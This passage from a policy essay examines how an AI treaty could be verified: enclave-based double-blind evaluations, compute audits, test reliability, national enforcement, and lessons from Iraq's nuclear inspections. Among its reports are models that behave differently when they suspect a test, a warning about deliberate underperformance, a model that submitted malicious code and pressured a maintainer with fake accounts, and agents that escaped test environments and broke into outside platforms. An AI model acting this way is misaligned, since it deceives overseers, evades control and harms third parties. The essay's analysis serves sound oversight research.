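4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The inspector also needs to know that this is the model people use. The enclave hashes the weights, and the inspector compares the hash with one taken either in the data center that serves the public or at the end of the training run. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a secure log of changes, which could show whether the released version differs only slightly from the tested one.

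In 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined rehearsed this process in a pilot. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models. Five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. The process took 28 minutes. The computers needed 71 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the result, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The pilot showed that two organizations could agree on a joint computation and carry it out, but neither had a real secret at stake, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges.

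A pilot with real secrets followed in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a Gemini model without seeing its weights, and without Google seeing their questions. The evaluators were Singapore's AI safety institute and AVERI, an American research institute. AVERI used questions never before put to a model, covering weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards.

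The pilot's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that the pilot still required a lot of trust. It says that an enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In this case Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. Some of the code that ran the model was also proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't confirm everything it did. AVERI knowingly accepted these terms, which seems reasonable for a test among willing partners, but a rival government probably wouldn't. China would also have to trust keys issued by an American chip company.

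Enclaves can have ordinary security flaws as well. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a system that uses enclaves to keep users' messages secret from Meta. Eight were serious enough that an attacker might have got around the privacy protections. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but that it might be "foolhardy" to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. Current versions also generally don't suit the most powerful models, because their weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 verification researchers and engineers.

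### Checking without trusting the other side's chips

For the most sensitive models, Harack proposes a neutral data center that both sides guard. A state would run its models on its own chips, which would record hashes of the work in a way the other side could trust. It would later bring the data to the neutral site, where the hashes would show whether the data matched the original work. The verifier would run its tests there, and only the results would leave. The hashes matter because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, a secure building doesn't show that a state has brought the right model.

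*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft that Naci Cankaya of MIRI published in June 2026, proposes keeping the data with the state. Network taps would hash everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips, and the verifier would receive only the hashes. Later, the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the state would have to enter the matching data into a sealed facility on its own premises. Each side would have its own computer there to rerun the declared model on the recorded request and check that it gave the recorded answer. The computers would then compare verdicts, and nothing would leave the facility unless the verdicts matched.

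If the state can't produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the model gives a different answer the second time, or the two computers' results differ, the parties investigate. The parties have to inspect some simple optical parts together, such as glass splitters that copy a signal and links that carry data in only one direction, but neither side has to trust the other's chips.

Suppose inspectors have tested a model and put its hash on an approved list. They could then recompute a sample of a data center's answers to confirm that it was running that model and had not substituted a stronger one. However, AI chips can produce slightly different answers to the same request, because they may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A state could then blame a real mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026)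 addresses this problem by making the answers exactly reproducible.

Cankaya's *Research Note* estimates that taps between a data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center itself, although tapping the traffic inside it would be harder. Cankaya published the system as a draft partly so that specialists would point out its mistakes, and nobody has yet shown that the whole system works against a determined state. A purely mathematical alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, would show that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Historically, these proofs have taken many orders of magnitude more computing than running the model, though the workshop account describes rapid progress.

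### What a score shows

Even if inspectors can prove that they tested the right model, its score depends heavily on how they ran the test. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup, and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Both figures come from ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If a treaty set a limit of 80%, the model would exceed it only with the adapted setup. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but a test that does could have the same problem.

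The incentives would be worse under a treaty. OpenAI had reason to look for a setup that got the best performance from its model. A developer that could lose the right to release a model would prefer a low score, and foreign inspectors would have to find the better setup themselves, for a model they had never used. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers, or the models themselves, may deliberately underperform, and that it may be impossible to prove that inspectors have seen the best a sufficiently advanced system can do.

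Negotiators could write one test setup into the treaty. Anyone could then repeat the test, but it would tend to understate what a model can do once users have learned to get more out of it. Negotiators could instead count the best score that inspectors achieve within a fixed period, such as 30 days. That score would be closer to what the model can actually do, but the parties would probably argue about how much access and help the inspectors were entitled to.

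The need for access also conflicts with the need for secrecy. Enclaves work best when both sides approve a fixed program in advance, but a thorough tester adapts the test to what the model does, and may want to retrain the model or look at its inner workings. Scher and Thiergart think human inspectors in a jointly trusted data center may suit this testing better, though the developer would then have to worry about what the inspectors remember.

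Tests also go out of date. AISI says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it has been building progressively harder cyber tests since 2023 to keep pace with the models. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, from March 2026, concludes that models' abilities are still outpacing evaluators' capacity to test them. A treaty that named particular tests would need a quick way to replace them.

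### Models that suspect a test

Unlike the capability evaluations discussed so far, alignment evaluations test how a model behaves, for example whether it will break a rule to finish a task. A model that detects such a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes good behavior in those tests less reassuring. The figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was in a test, that its suspicion changed its behavior, or that it can tell tests from real work. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, it might behave the same way in both.

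*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked for an effect of this awareness on behavior. An investigator examined the model's internal workings, and a judge scored the evidence. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the choices changed, or by how much, so outsiders can't correct for the effect.

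Test awareness can make a test much less informative without making it useless. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would behave dangerously, and a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 5%. If test awareness cuts the catch rate to 40%, a pass lowers the chance only to about 14%, but a failure still raises it to 67%.

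Bad results therefore deserve attention even when a model thinks the situation is artificial. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says the attempt did no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a problem, whatever the model believes about its surroundings.

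Good results are harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognized that they were being tested. If a developer and a friendly government institute can't settle that question, two rival governments would probably find it harder.

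Some problems appear only after testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed an earlier model for 24 hours before wider internal use, and that the most concerning behavior emerged only during that use. The article argues for gradual release and continued monitoring. In a treaty, those measures would belong to the use layer.

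### Rules on use

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) is the most detailed study of which AI rules states could verify. It compares what states could verify at the time with what they might be able to verify after five years of serious effort.

| Kind of agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
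|---|---|---|
| Rules on computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The forecast for data centers is fairly robust because Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard. They assumed developers could train large models across many small sites, algorithms might improve rapidly, and armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work. One of their schemes needs special monitoring hardware in data centers and a mutually verified data center for private computations. Weapons are harder to verify because they move around and no military wants a rival to examine how its weapons work.

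"Rules on computing in data centers" covers which model runs and what safeguards run with it, but it is less clear whether the purpose of the work is also covered. The June 2026 design treats using an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. Its verifiers would use software to read the sampled requests and answers, but Cankaya concedes that purposes can be hard to define in a program.

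Sampling is more likely to detect large violations than small ones. Suppose the verifier examines one answer in 10,000, and the software recognizes a forbidden answer one time in five. If a propaganda campaign needs 100,000 answers, about ten of them would be sampled, and the chance that the software recognizes at least one is about 86%. For an operation that needs only 1,000 answers, the chance is 2%. If the verifier sampled a million answers a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 would also produce 100 false alarms a day.

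Negotiators could avoid some of this by regulating how a data center runs its models. For example, they could require an approved filter on every request, and verifiers could recompute a sample of the filter's decisions. Scher and Thiergart say that for any such rule, the verifier must know about every running copy of the model, and each copy must have the required oversight. They think the most promising way to ensure the verifier knows about every copy is to keep the weights in a few closely guarded data centers.

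Even a model's developer may know little about how it is used. In 2026, during the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using Palantir's Maven targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reported that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The military may have records that would answer the question, but a foreign inspector would need its permission to see them and would start with less information than Amodei had.

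Companies can see much more of how a model is used when customers access it through the company's own service. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and the Iranians had invented seven journalists whose names appeared on nearly 100 articles. So a company can sometimes identify a forbidden purpose even when users try to hide it. But some of the Russian claims had spread far enough to draw official denials before OpenAI detected the campaign, and nobody knows how many campaigns it missed. OpenAI was also policing foreign users, whereas a treaty would need companies to report their own governments or let outsiders inspect the same records.

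### Whether tests and compute checks fail for different reasons

Supporters of layered agreements can accept most of these problems and still defend imperfect tests, provided that tests and compute checks make different mistakes.

Invalid evaluation results mostly have different causes from failures of hardware checks. A power meter can miss a training run because its readings are imprecise, and an inventory can miss chips that somebody has hidden. An evaluation can give an invalid result because its questions were too easy or the model suspected a test. A second or third evaluation of the same kind would add less assurance than the first, because a model that recognizes one test may recognize the others.

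Authenticity checks, by contrast, can depend on the same equipment as the compute checks. Cankaya's design uses one set of taps, hashes and sealed computers to check training runs, the list of approved models and forbidden uses. Sharing the equipment saves money, but a flaw in it would affect all three layers at once. Scher and Thiergart mention a cruder method that avoids this problem but works only for publicly available models. An evaluator uses the model as an ordinary customer would, repeats the tests and sees whether it performs like the model tested earlier. This requires no access to the developer's chips.

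The compute checks and the tests also both depend on what the state declares. Suppose 100 states each carry out an oversized run, and the compute checks miss 40 of them. Twenty of the missed runs use chips missing from the inventory, 10 use known chips that the state says are doing other work, and 10 are declared training runs whose size the state understates. Only the last 10 produce a model that the state submits for testing. If the test catches half of those, the number of runs caught rises from 60 to 65. It would rise to 80 if the test did not depend on the state's declarations and caught half of all 40 missed runs.

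Tests add more against an efficient run that the state declares, because the compute checks have no violation to find there.

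## Whether states will enforce the rules at home

A safety test protects people only if someone can make the developer hold back a model that fails. Treaties bind states, but companies own most of the chips, run most of the tests and keep the logs of what customers do with their models. Each state therefore needs national implementation, meaning the laws, regulators and penalties that make its companies and agencies obey. All three layers depend on it, because developers will report the size of a training run, admit testers and hand over logs more reliably if refusing is illegal.

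For now, AI labs alone control what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*. A government could change that with a law, but it may see its leading developer as a national asset or want to use AI in ways the treaty forbids. In the opening example, the government that would appoint the AI regulator also runs the agency that attacks foreign power grids.

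### Unable, unwilling or behind the violation

Which checks still work depends on why a state fails to enforce the rules. It may lack inspectors, laws or control over local officials. It may be able to enforce the rules but choose not to, for example by ignoring a company's implausible compute reports. Or it may direct the violation itself and use its regulator to help hide it.

| The state | National regulator | Foreign inspectors | Whistleblowers | Foreign intelligence |
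|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot enforce | Misses violations, but may improve with money and training | Can work with the government's help | Can report to a government that wants to know | Can pass on tips that the government will use |
| Will not enforce | Exists mostly on paper | Can work at declared sites, with delays | Risk their jobs | Works, but the government may ignore the tips |
| Directs the violation | May supply false evidence | See what the state lets them see | Risk prison | Works against active counterintelligence |

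Suppose a national regulator has a 0.5 chance of detecting a forbidden training run, foreign inspectors have a 0.4 chance and foreign intelligence has a 0.3 chance, all independent of one another. The chance that at least one of them detects it is 0.79. If the state has no working regulator, that chance falls to 0.58. If the state directs the violation, it can also steer the inspectors toward the wrong buildings. If that cuts the inspectors' chance to 0.1, the combined chance falls to 0.37.

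A verifier who finds evidence of a prohibited training run also has to decide whom to tell. A government that missed the run because it lacked inspectors would probably welcome the evidence and shut the run down, but one that ordered the run would learn which of its secrets had leaked and could move the chips before anyone arrived.

### Why states break agreements

Scholars have long disputed how often each case arises. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who had served in the US government, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states mostly keep their treaties. Governments usually negotiate terms that suit them, and officials save effort by following a settled rule and feel some obligation to keep a promise. Chayes and Chayes attribute most failures to comply to unclear wording, limited capacity and the time that social and economic changes take. They accept that some governments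 cheat deliberately but consider this uncommon. They would rely more on reporting, technical help and negotiation than on sanctions.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that high rates of compliance may only show that governments prefer undemanding treaties. A state can easily comply with a treaty that asks for little more than it would have done anyway. The three call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they otherwise would have. Deep agreements create more temptation to cheat and, they argue, need stronger punishment. The earlier condition for when cheating is worthwhile gives the same result. With a detection probability of 0.5, the loss has to exceed the gain to deter cheating, so a limit that triples the gain also triples the loss needed.

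Chemical disarmament provides examples of both problems. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States had to destroy its declared stockpile by April 2012. It finished in July 2023, after reporting the delays openly. Russia announced that it had finished in 2017. In March 2018, someone used a Novichok nerve agent in England to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and the British government held the Russian state responsible. More money and better engineering could have sped up the American program, but they would not have stopped a state that destroyed its declared weapons from keeping an undeclared supply.

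A layered agreement would probably combine shallow and deep obligations. Leading developers already test their models, so a duty to test would change little for them until a model fails and they have to hold it back. A compute limit below what they would otherwise use would constrain them much more. A promise not to run models in secret might be the hardest obligation for an intelligence agency to keep. If Downs and his colleagues are right, other governments could learn little from years of punctual test reports about whether a state would respect the compute limit once complying became difficult.

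Chayes and Chayes seem more persuasive about countries without leading AI companies. Those governments would gain little from cheating, and most have few people who can evaluate a frontier model. Their regulators would have more to learn with each added layer, and shared tests and training would probably do more than threats to help them comply. The United States and China have far more to gain from breaking a deep agreement, so the argument of Downs and his colleagues matters more for them.

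### The United States

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord in September. They have now agreed to dates for carrying it out, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

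Outside auditors could become useful to a treaty, since someone has to check the records behind a national declaration. But the pledges are voluntary, each company hires its own auditor, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government also announced no way to enforce the accord. President Trump, who called the commitments "morally binding," continues to oppose federal legislation, and Congress is deadlocked.

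State laws and lawsuits fill some of the gap. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Duball describes a class action filed in a California court over the break-in. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even though the agents acted autonomously. Such lawsuits might make developers more careful, but they come after the harm and need a victim who knows about it, so nobody would have an obvious reason to sue over a secret training run.

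The US government can restrain an AI developer quickly when it wants to. In June 2026, as Dodge and Hochberg recount, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a vaguely worded letter telling it to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. But no US law requires the government to restrain a developer when the president would rather not. This would matter to another country deciding whether to accept a treaty, because the administration could later withdraw the restriction.

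### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest toward binding enforcement. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion. If the Commission caught half of all violations and always imposed the largest fine, a company that considered only the fine would gain on average from any violation worth more than €1.2 billion to it. Losing access to the European market could cost it far more.

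The escaped agents were the Commission's first hard case. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The first round of requests went to the most advanced developers generally and covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A treaty's evaluation and use layers would require much the same information.

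Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. It exempts research, and both incidents took place during testing. The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run from the start of a large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replies that the Act is "product legislation", designed for things put on the market, so using it against unreleased models raises difficult questions. Some of Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the escapes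 as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

Some of the most dangerous work may happen before a model is released. If a national law applied only to products, the safety institutes in Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty might have no legal right to test a model during development. The law implementing the treaty would need to explicitly cover training and internal use.

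The EU also has limited capacity to enforce the AI Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the necessary powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. The office also depends on companies to report their own accidents. In May, OpenAI models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never filed the required report.

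So far the EU looks more like the willing but overstretched government that Chayes and Chayes describe. More staff would help it deal with OpenAI's missing reports, but not with a member state's army using AI, because the AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

### China

*A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would give national regulators the power to shut down training runs, revoke licenses and prosecute developers. It also calls for those regulators to be adequately independent of political decisions. That fits poorly with China's system, in which regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party. A regulator that found a violation by a favored company could be pressured to understate the size of a training run or accept a weak test.

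China's binding Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures don't apply to organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they leave out much of the research and internal use that a treaty would most need to cover.

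The Cyberspace Administration often enforces its rules in campaigns. It said that in the first stage of a 2025 campaign it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items of content. Most of this enforcement targeted things like fraud, impersonation and forbidden content, so it gives little indication of how the same officials would treat a national champion that exceeded a compute limit.

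Chinese regulators have shown that they can stop a large company. In November 2020, they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology firm, two days before trading was due to begin. The listing would have been the world's largest at the time. This is some evidence against the idea that Chinese companies ignore their government. But it also makes the regulators' lack of independence a serious problem, because a regulator that acts forcefully on the leadership's wishes will probably also stand aside when told to.

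Local governments may break the rules even when the central government wants them enforced. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. They changed their behavior after the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed them. A province with a prized AI company and an expensive new data center might behave in the same way. The central government could then help enforce the treaty, and foreign inspectors might work well alongside its teams, but none of this would help if Beijing itself had ordered the cheating.

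### What happens to employees who talk

Staff can reveal violations that a regulator has missed or chosen to ignore, but their willingness to do so depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. That is why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in autumn 2026 matters here. News of the dismissal broke on October 1, and the three published an open letter a week later (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

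OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

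The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have a good reason that it can't explain without disclosing more confidential information, and the researchers have an interest in defending themselves. They weren't reporting a crime to a government, so this was not whistleblowing in the usual sense. But under a treaty, conversations between a company's researchers and its outside evaluators would be a large part of the evaluation layer, and the researchers warn in their letter that former colleagues have become afraid to speak.

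Even a modest amount of fear could make a report much less likely. In the earlier example of 287 people who knew about a violation, one well-publicized dismissal might discourage all of them, lowering each person's chance of reporting it from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one report would then fall from about 94% to about 25%, even though the number of potential whistleblowers would be the same.

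Laws can offer whistleblowers some protection. California passed one for AI workers in 2025, though late amendments narrowed who qualifies (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). A treaty could require each member to protect anyone who speaks to an accredited evaluator about compliance, regardless of the employer's confidentiality policy. This would help most when a company is deceiving its government. But an employee who revealed the government's own secret project to foreign inspectors might be charged with espionage, even in a democracy. Israel imprisoned the technician Mordechai Vanunu for 18 years after he revealed details of its nuclear weapons program to a British newspaper in 1986.

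### Whether treaties bind democracies more tightly

Dodge and Hochberg's claim that a treaty would restrain American companies and leave Chinese ones free has some historical support. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and secretly expanded a weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. A country with a free press, independent courts and an opposition looking for scandals would struggle to hide anything that large for as long. The OpenAI researchers lost their jobs, but they could publish their letter and newspapers could report it.

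The claim that treaties are enforced as law in the United States is weaker. Many treaties have little effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners that they could contact their consulate. The court required the United States to review their cases, and President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. The Supreme Court decided in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that neither the ruling nor the president's instruction bound Texas, and Texas executed one of the prisoners that August.

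Even when Congress does act, it may let the government avoid some treaty obligations. The American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A law carrying out an AI treaty would probably include a similar clause, and the data centers that other countries most wanted to inspect would be the most likely to fall under it.

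The two countries would therefore probably differ in how well they enforce the rules against private companies, provided that Congress passes a law, which it currently shows no sign of doing. An American developer would have to worry about courts, journalists and its own staff. The difference is smaller for a secret government project, because classification limits what any of them can learn. China would have its own reasons to doubt that American law would reveal such a project.

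### Whether foreign checks can make up for weak national ones

In the example with three checks, foreign inspectors would have to raise their detection probability from 0.4 to 0.7 to make up for the missing national regulator. That might be possible at a large declared data center. Inspectors could live nearby, install power meters and network taps, and send the readings straight to an international body so that no ministry could edit them. They would still need the state's permission, as inspectors did in North Korea.

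China's civilian nuclear industry offers a partial model, since the IAEA inspects some plants there and works with Chinese agencies that have no real political independence. Competent staff and outside verification can partly make up for that lack of independence. But China, as a recognized nuclear weapon state, chooses which facilities to offer for inspection. An AI treaty that followed this example would leave out military data centers.

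Foreign intelligence doesn't need the state's permission, so it is the main check left when the state directs the violation, but it can be very slow. Western governments suspected the Soviet biological weapons program, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. By then the program was well over a decade old. If each of its workers had independently had even a 1% chance of revealing it, somebody would almost certainly have done so much earlier. Their chances weren't independent, because the state controlled who could travel and punished disclosure severely, which discouraged all of them at once.

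The convention had no inspectors, so we can't tell from this case how much sooner inspections would have exposed the program. A secret AI project could also need far fewer people and achieve its purpose in months.

Foreign checks can best replace national ones in the compute layer, which leaves the most physical evidence. In the evaluation layer, foreign testers can examine any model that a company sells to the public, but they need a government's help to examine models that aren't sold publicly. The use layer depends most on national authorities, because they control the logs and may be the users themselves. A treaty could require governments to open those logs to foreign inspectors, but an agency running a model in secret would withhold its logs.

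## Whether more layers create false confidence or make agreement harder

If an agency hides its logs, the treaty's other checks could still find no violations every year. Critics of layered agreements worry that those results would reassure governments more than they should. They also worry that negotiators would spend years on layers that add little, or fail to agree on any treaty because of them.

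### How much a clean report should reassure

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival is cheating. A year passes and no check raises an alarm. Leaving aside false alarms, the chance that the rival is cheating anyway is

0.2 × (1 − P) / (0.2 × (1 − P) + 0.8),

where P is the total detection probability. If the government believes that P is 0.79, its estimate falls from 20% to about 5%. If P is really 0.10, the estimate should fall only to about 18%.

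Both values of P come from earlier examples. Three checks had a 0.79 chance of finding a forbidden training run in a declared data center, while the small undeclared model had a 0.10 chance of discovery. A government could make this mistake without anyone lying to it, by applying a figure that is right for one route to the whole treaty. More checks on declared data centers could make the mistake worse. If they raised the 0.79 chance to 0.90, the government's estimate would fall to about 2%, while the correct estimate for the small model would still be 18%.

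The mistake matters only if it changes a decision. Suppose a government could protect its power grid at a cost of 1 unit, which would prevent 10 units of damage if the rival is cheating. The protection is worth buying if the chance of cheating is above 10%. If the government estimates that chance at 5% when it should estimate 18%, it won't buy the protection and will be about 0.8 units worse off on average (0.18 × 10 − 1). The mistake wouldn't change the decision if the protection would prevent 100 units of damage, because it would be worth buying at either estimate, or if it would prevent only 4, because it wouldn't be worth buying at either. An error of this size therefore affects precautions that cost between about 5% and 18% of the damage they prevent.

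That range grows with each clean report.

| Years without an alarm | Estimated chance of cheating if P were 0.79 | Correct estimate if P is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 13% |

After five years, a government that trusted the wrong figure would reject nearly every precaution that imposed a noticeable burden. In the table, each year's checks have an independent chance of finding the model. If they miss it for the same reason every year, the correct estimate stays at 18%.

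Sagan's overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks, would have this effect. The arithmetic can't show whether governments read inspection reports this carelessly, but Iraq's nuclear program provides some evidence that they do.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq declared. These checks covered little, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad, where they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up not much more than a quarter of the site.

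In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA inspected Iraq again and announced that it could account for all the material under safeguards. The minister Douglas Hogg reported this to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1990). When another member asked him a week later to seek a report on the inspection's reliability, Hogg replied, "No; we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard, 1990).

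After Iraq lost the war over Kuwait, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far greater powers in Iraq in April 1991. Iraq at first denied having any material it could use in weapons. At Tuwaitha, inspectors found that someone had damaged buildings further after the bombing, apparently to hide what had gone on inside. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, they noticed that the electricity supply was much too large for that work.

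As soon as the first team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for calutrons, machines that separate the type of uranium used in bombs. A second team tracked the equipment to a military camp, where guards refused to let them in. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. On July 7 Iraq admitted to three methods of enriching uranium and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported. In September inspectors seized documents about bomb design.

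A witness told a 1993 hearing that the IAEA had consistently rated Iraq's compliance "exemplary" (Iran Watch, *Hearing on the Weaknesses in the International Atomic Energy Agency*). The witness also cited two former inspectors, who estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for its first bomb when it invaded Kuwait.

The inspectors had been broadly right about the declared material. Hogg still told Parliament that their reports had not indicated any significant diversion, but he added that Iraq had got around the safeguards (Hansard, 1991). His mistake in 1990, which is also the error in the calculation above, was to treat an accurate finding about part of one site as a reason for confidence in the whole system.

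It is harder to show that the inspections made anyone less watchful. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq also hid the extent of its program from US intelligence, which didn't depend on the IAEA. The inspections also didn't reassure Israel, which in 1981 bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards.

The reform that followed added new kinds of checks. According to FDD (2021), an American think tank, the IAEA's board recognized that the agency had to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency also began using more satellite images, environmental samples and intelligence from other states, some of which had already helped it in North Korea.

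These changes addressed the way Iraq had cheated. Every part of the Iraqi weapons program began at Tuwaitha, a site inspectors already visited, according to a training course from PNNL, a US national laboratory. According to an IAEA account, inspectors with wider authority could have prevented most of the secret work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. Ten visits a year to the same store would have achieved much less. Iraq is therefore a good argument for adding a check on a route that has none, though a state can still decline to join the protocol.

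### The Soviet biological weapons program

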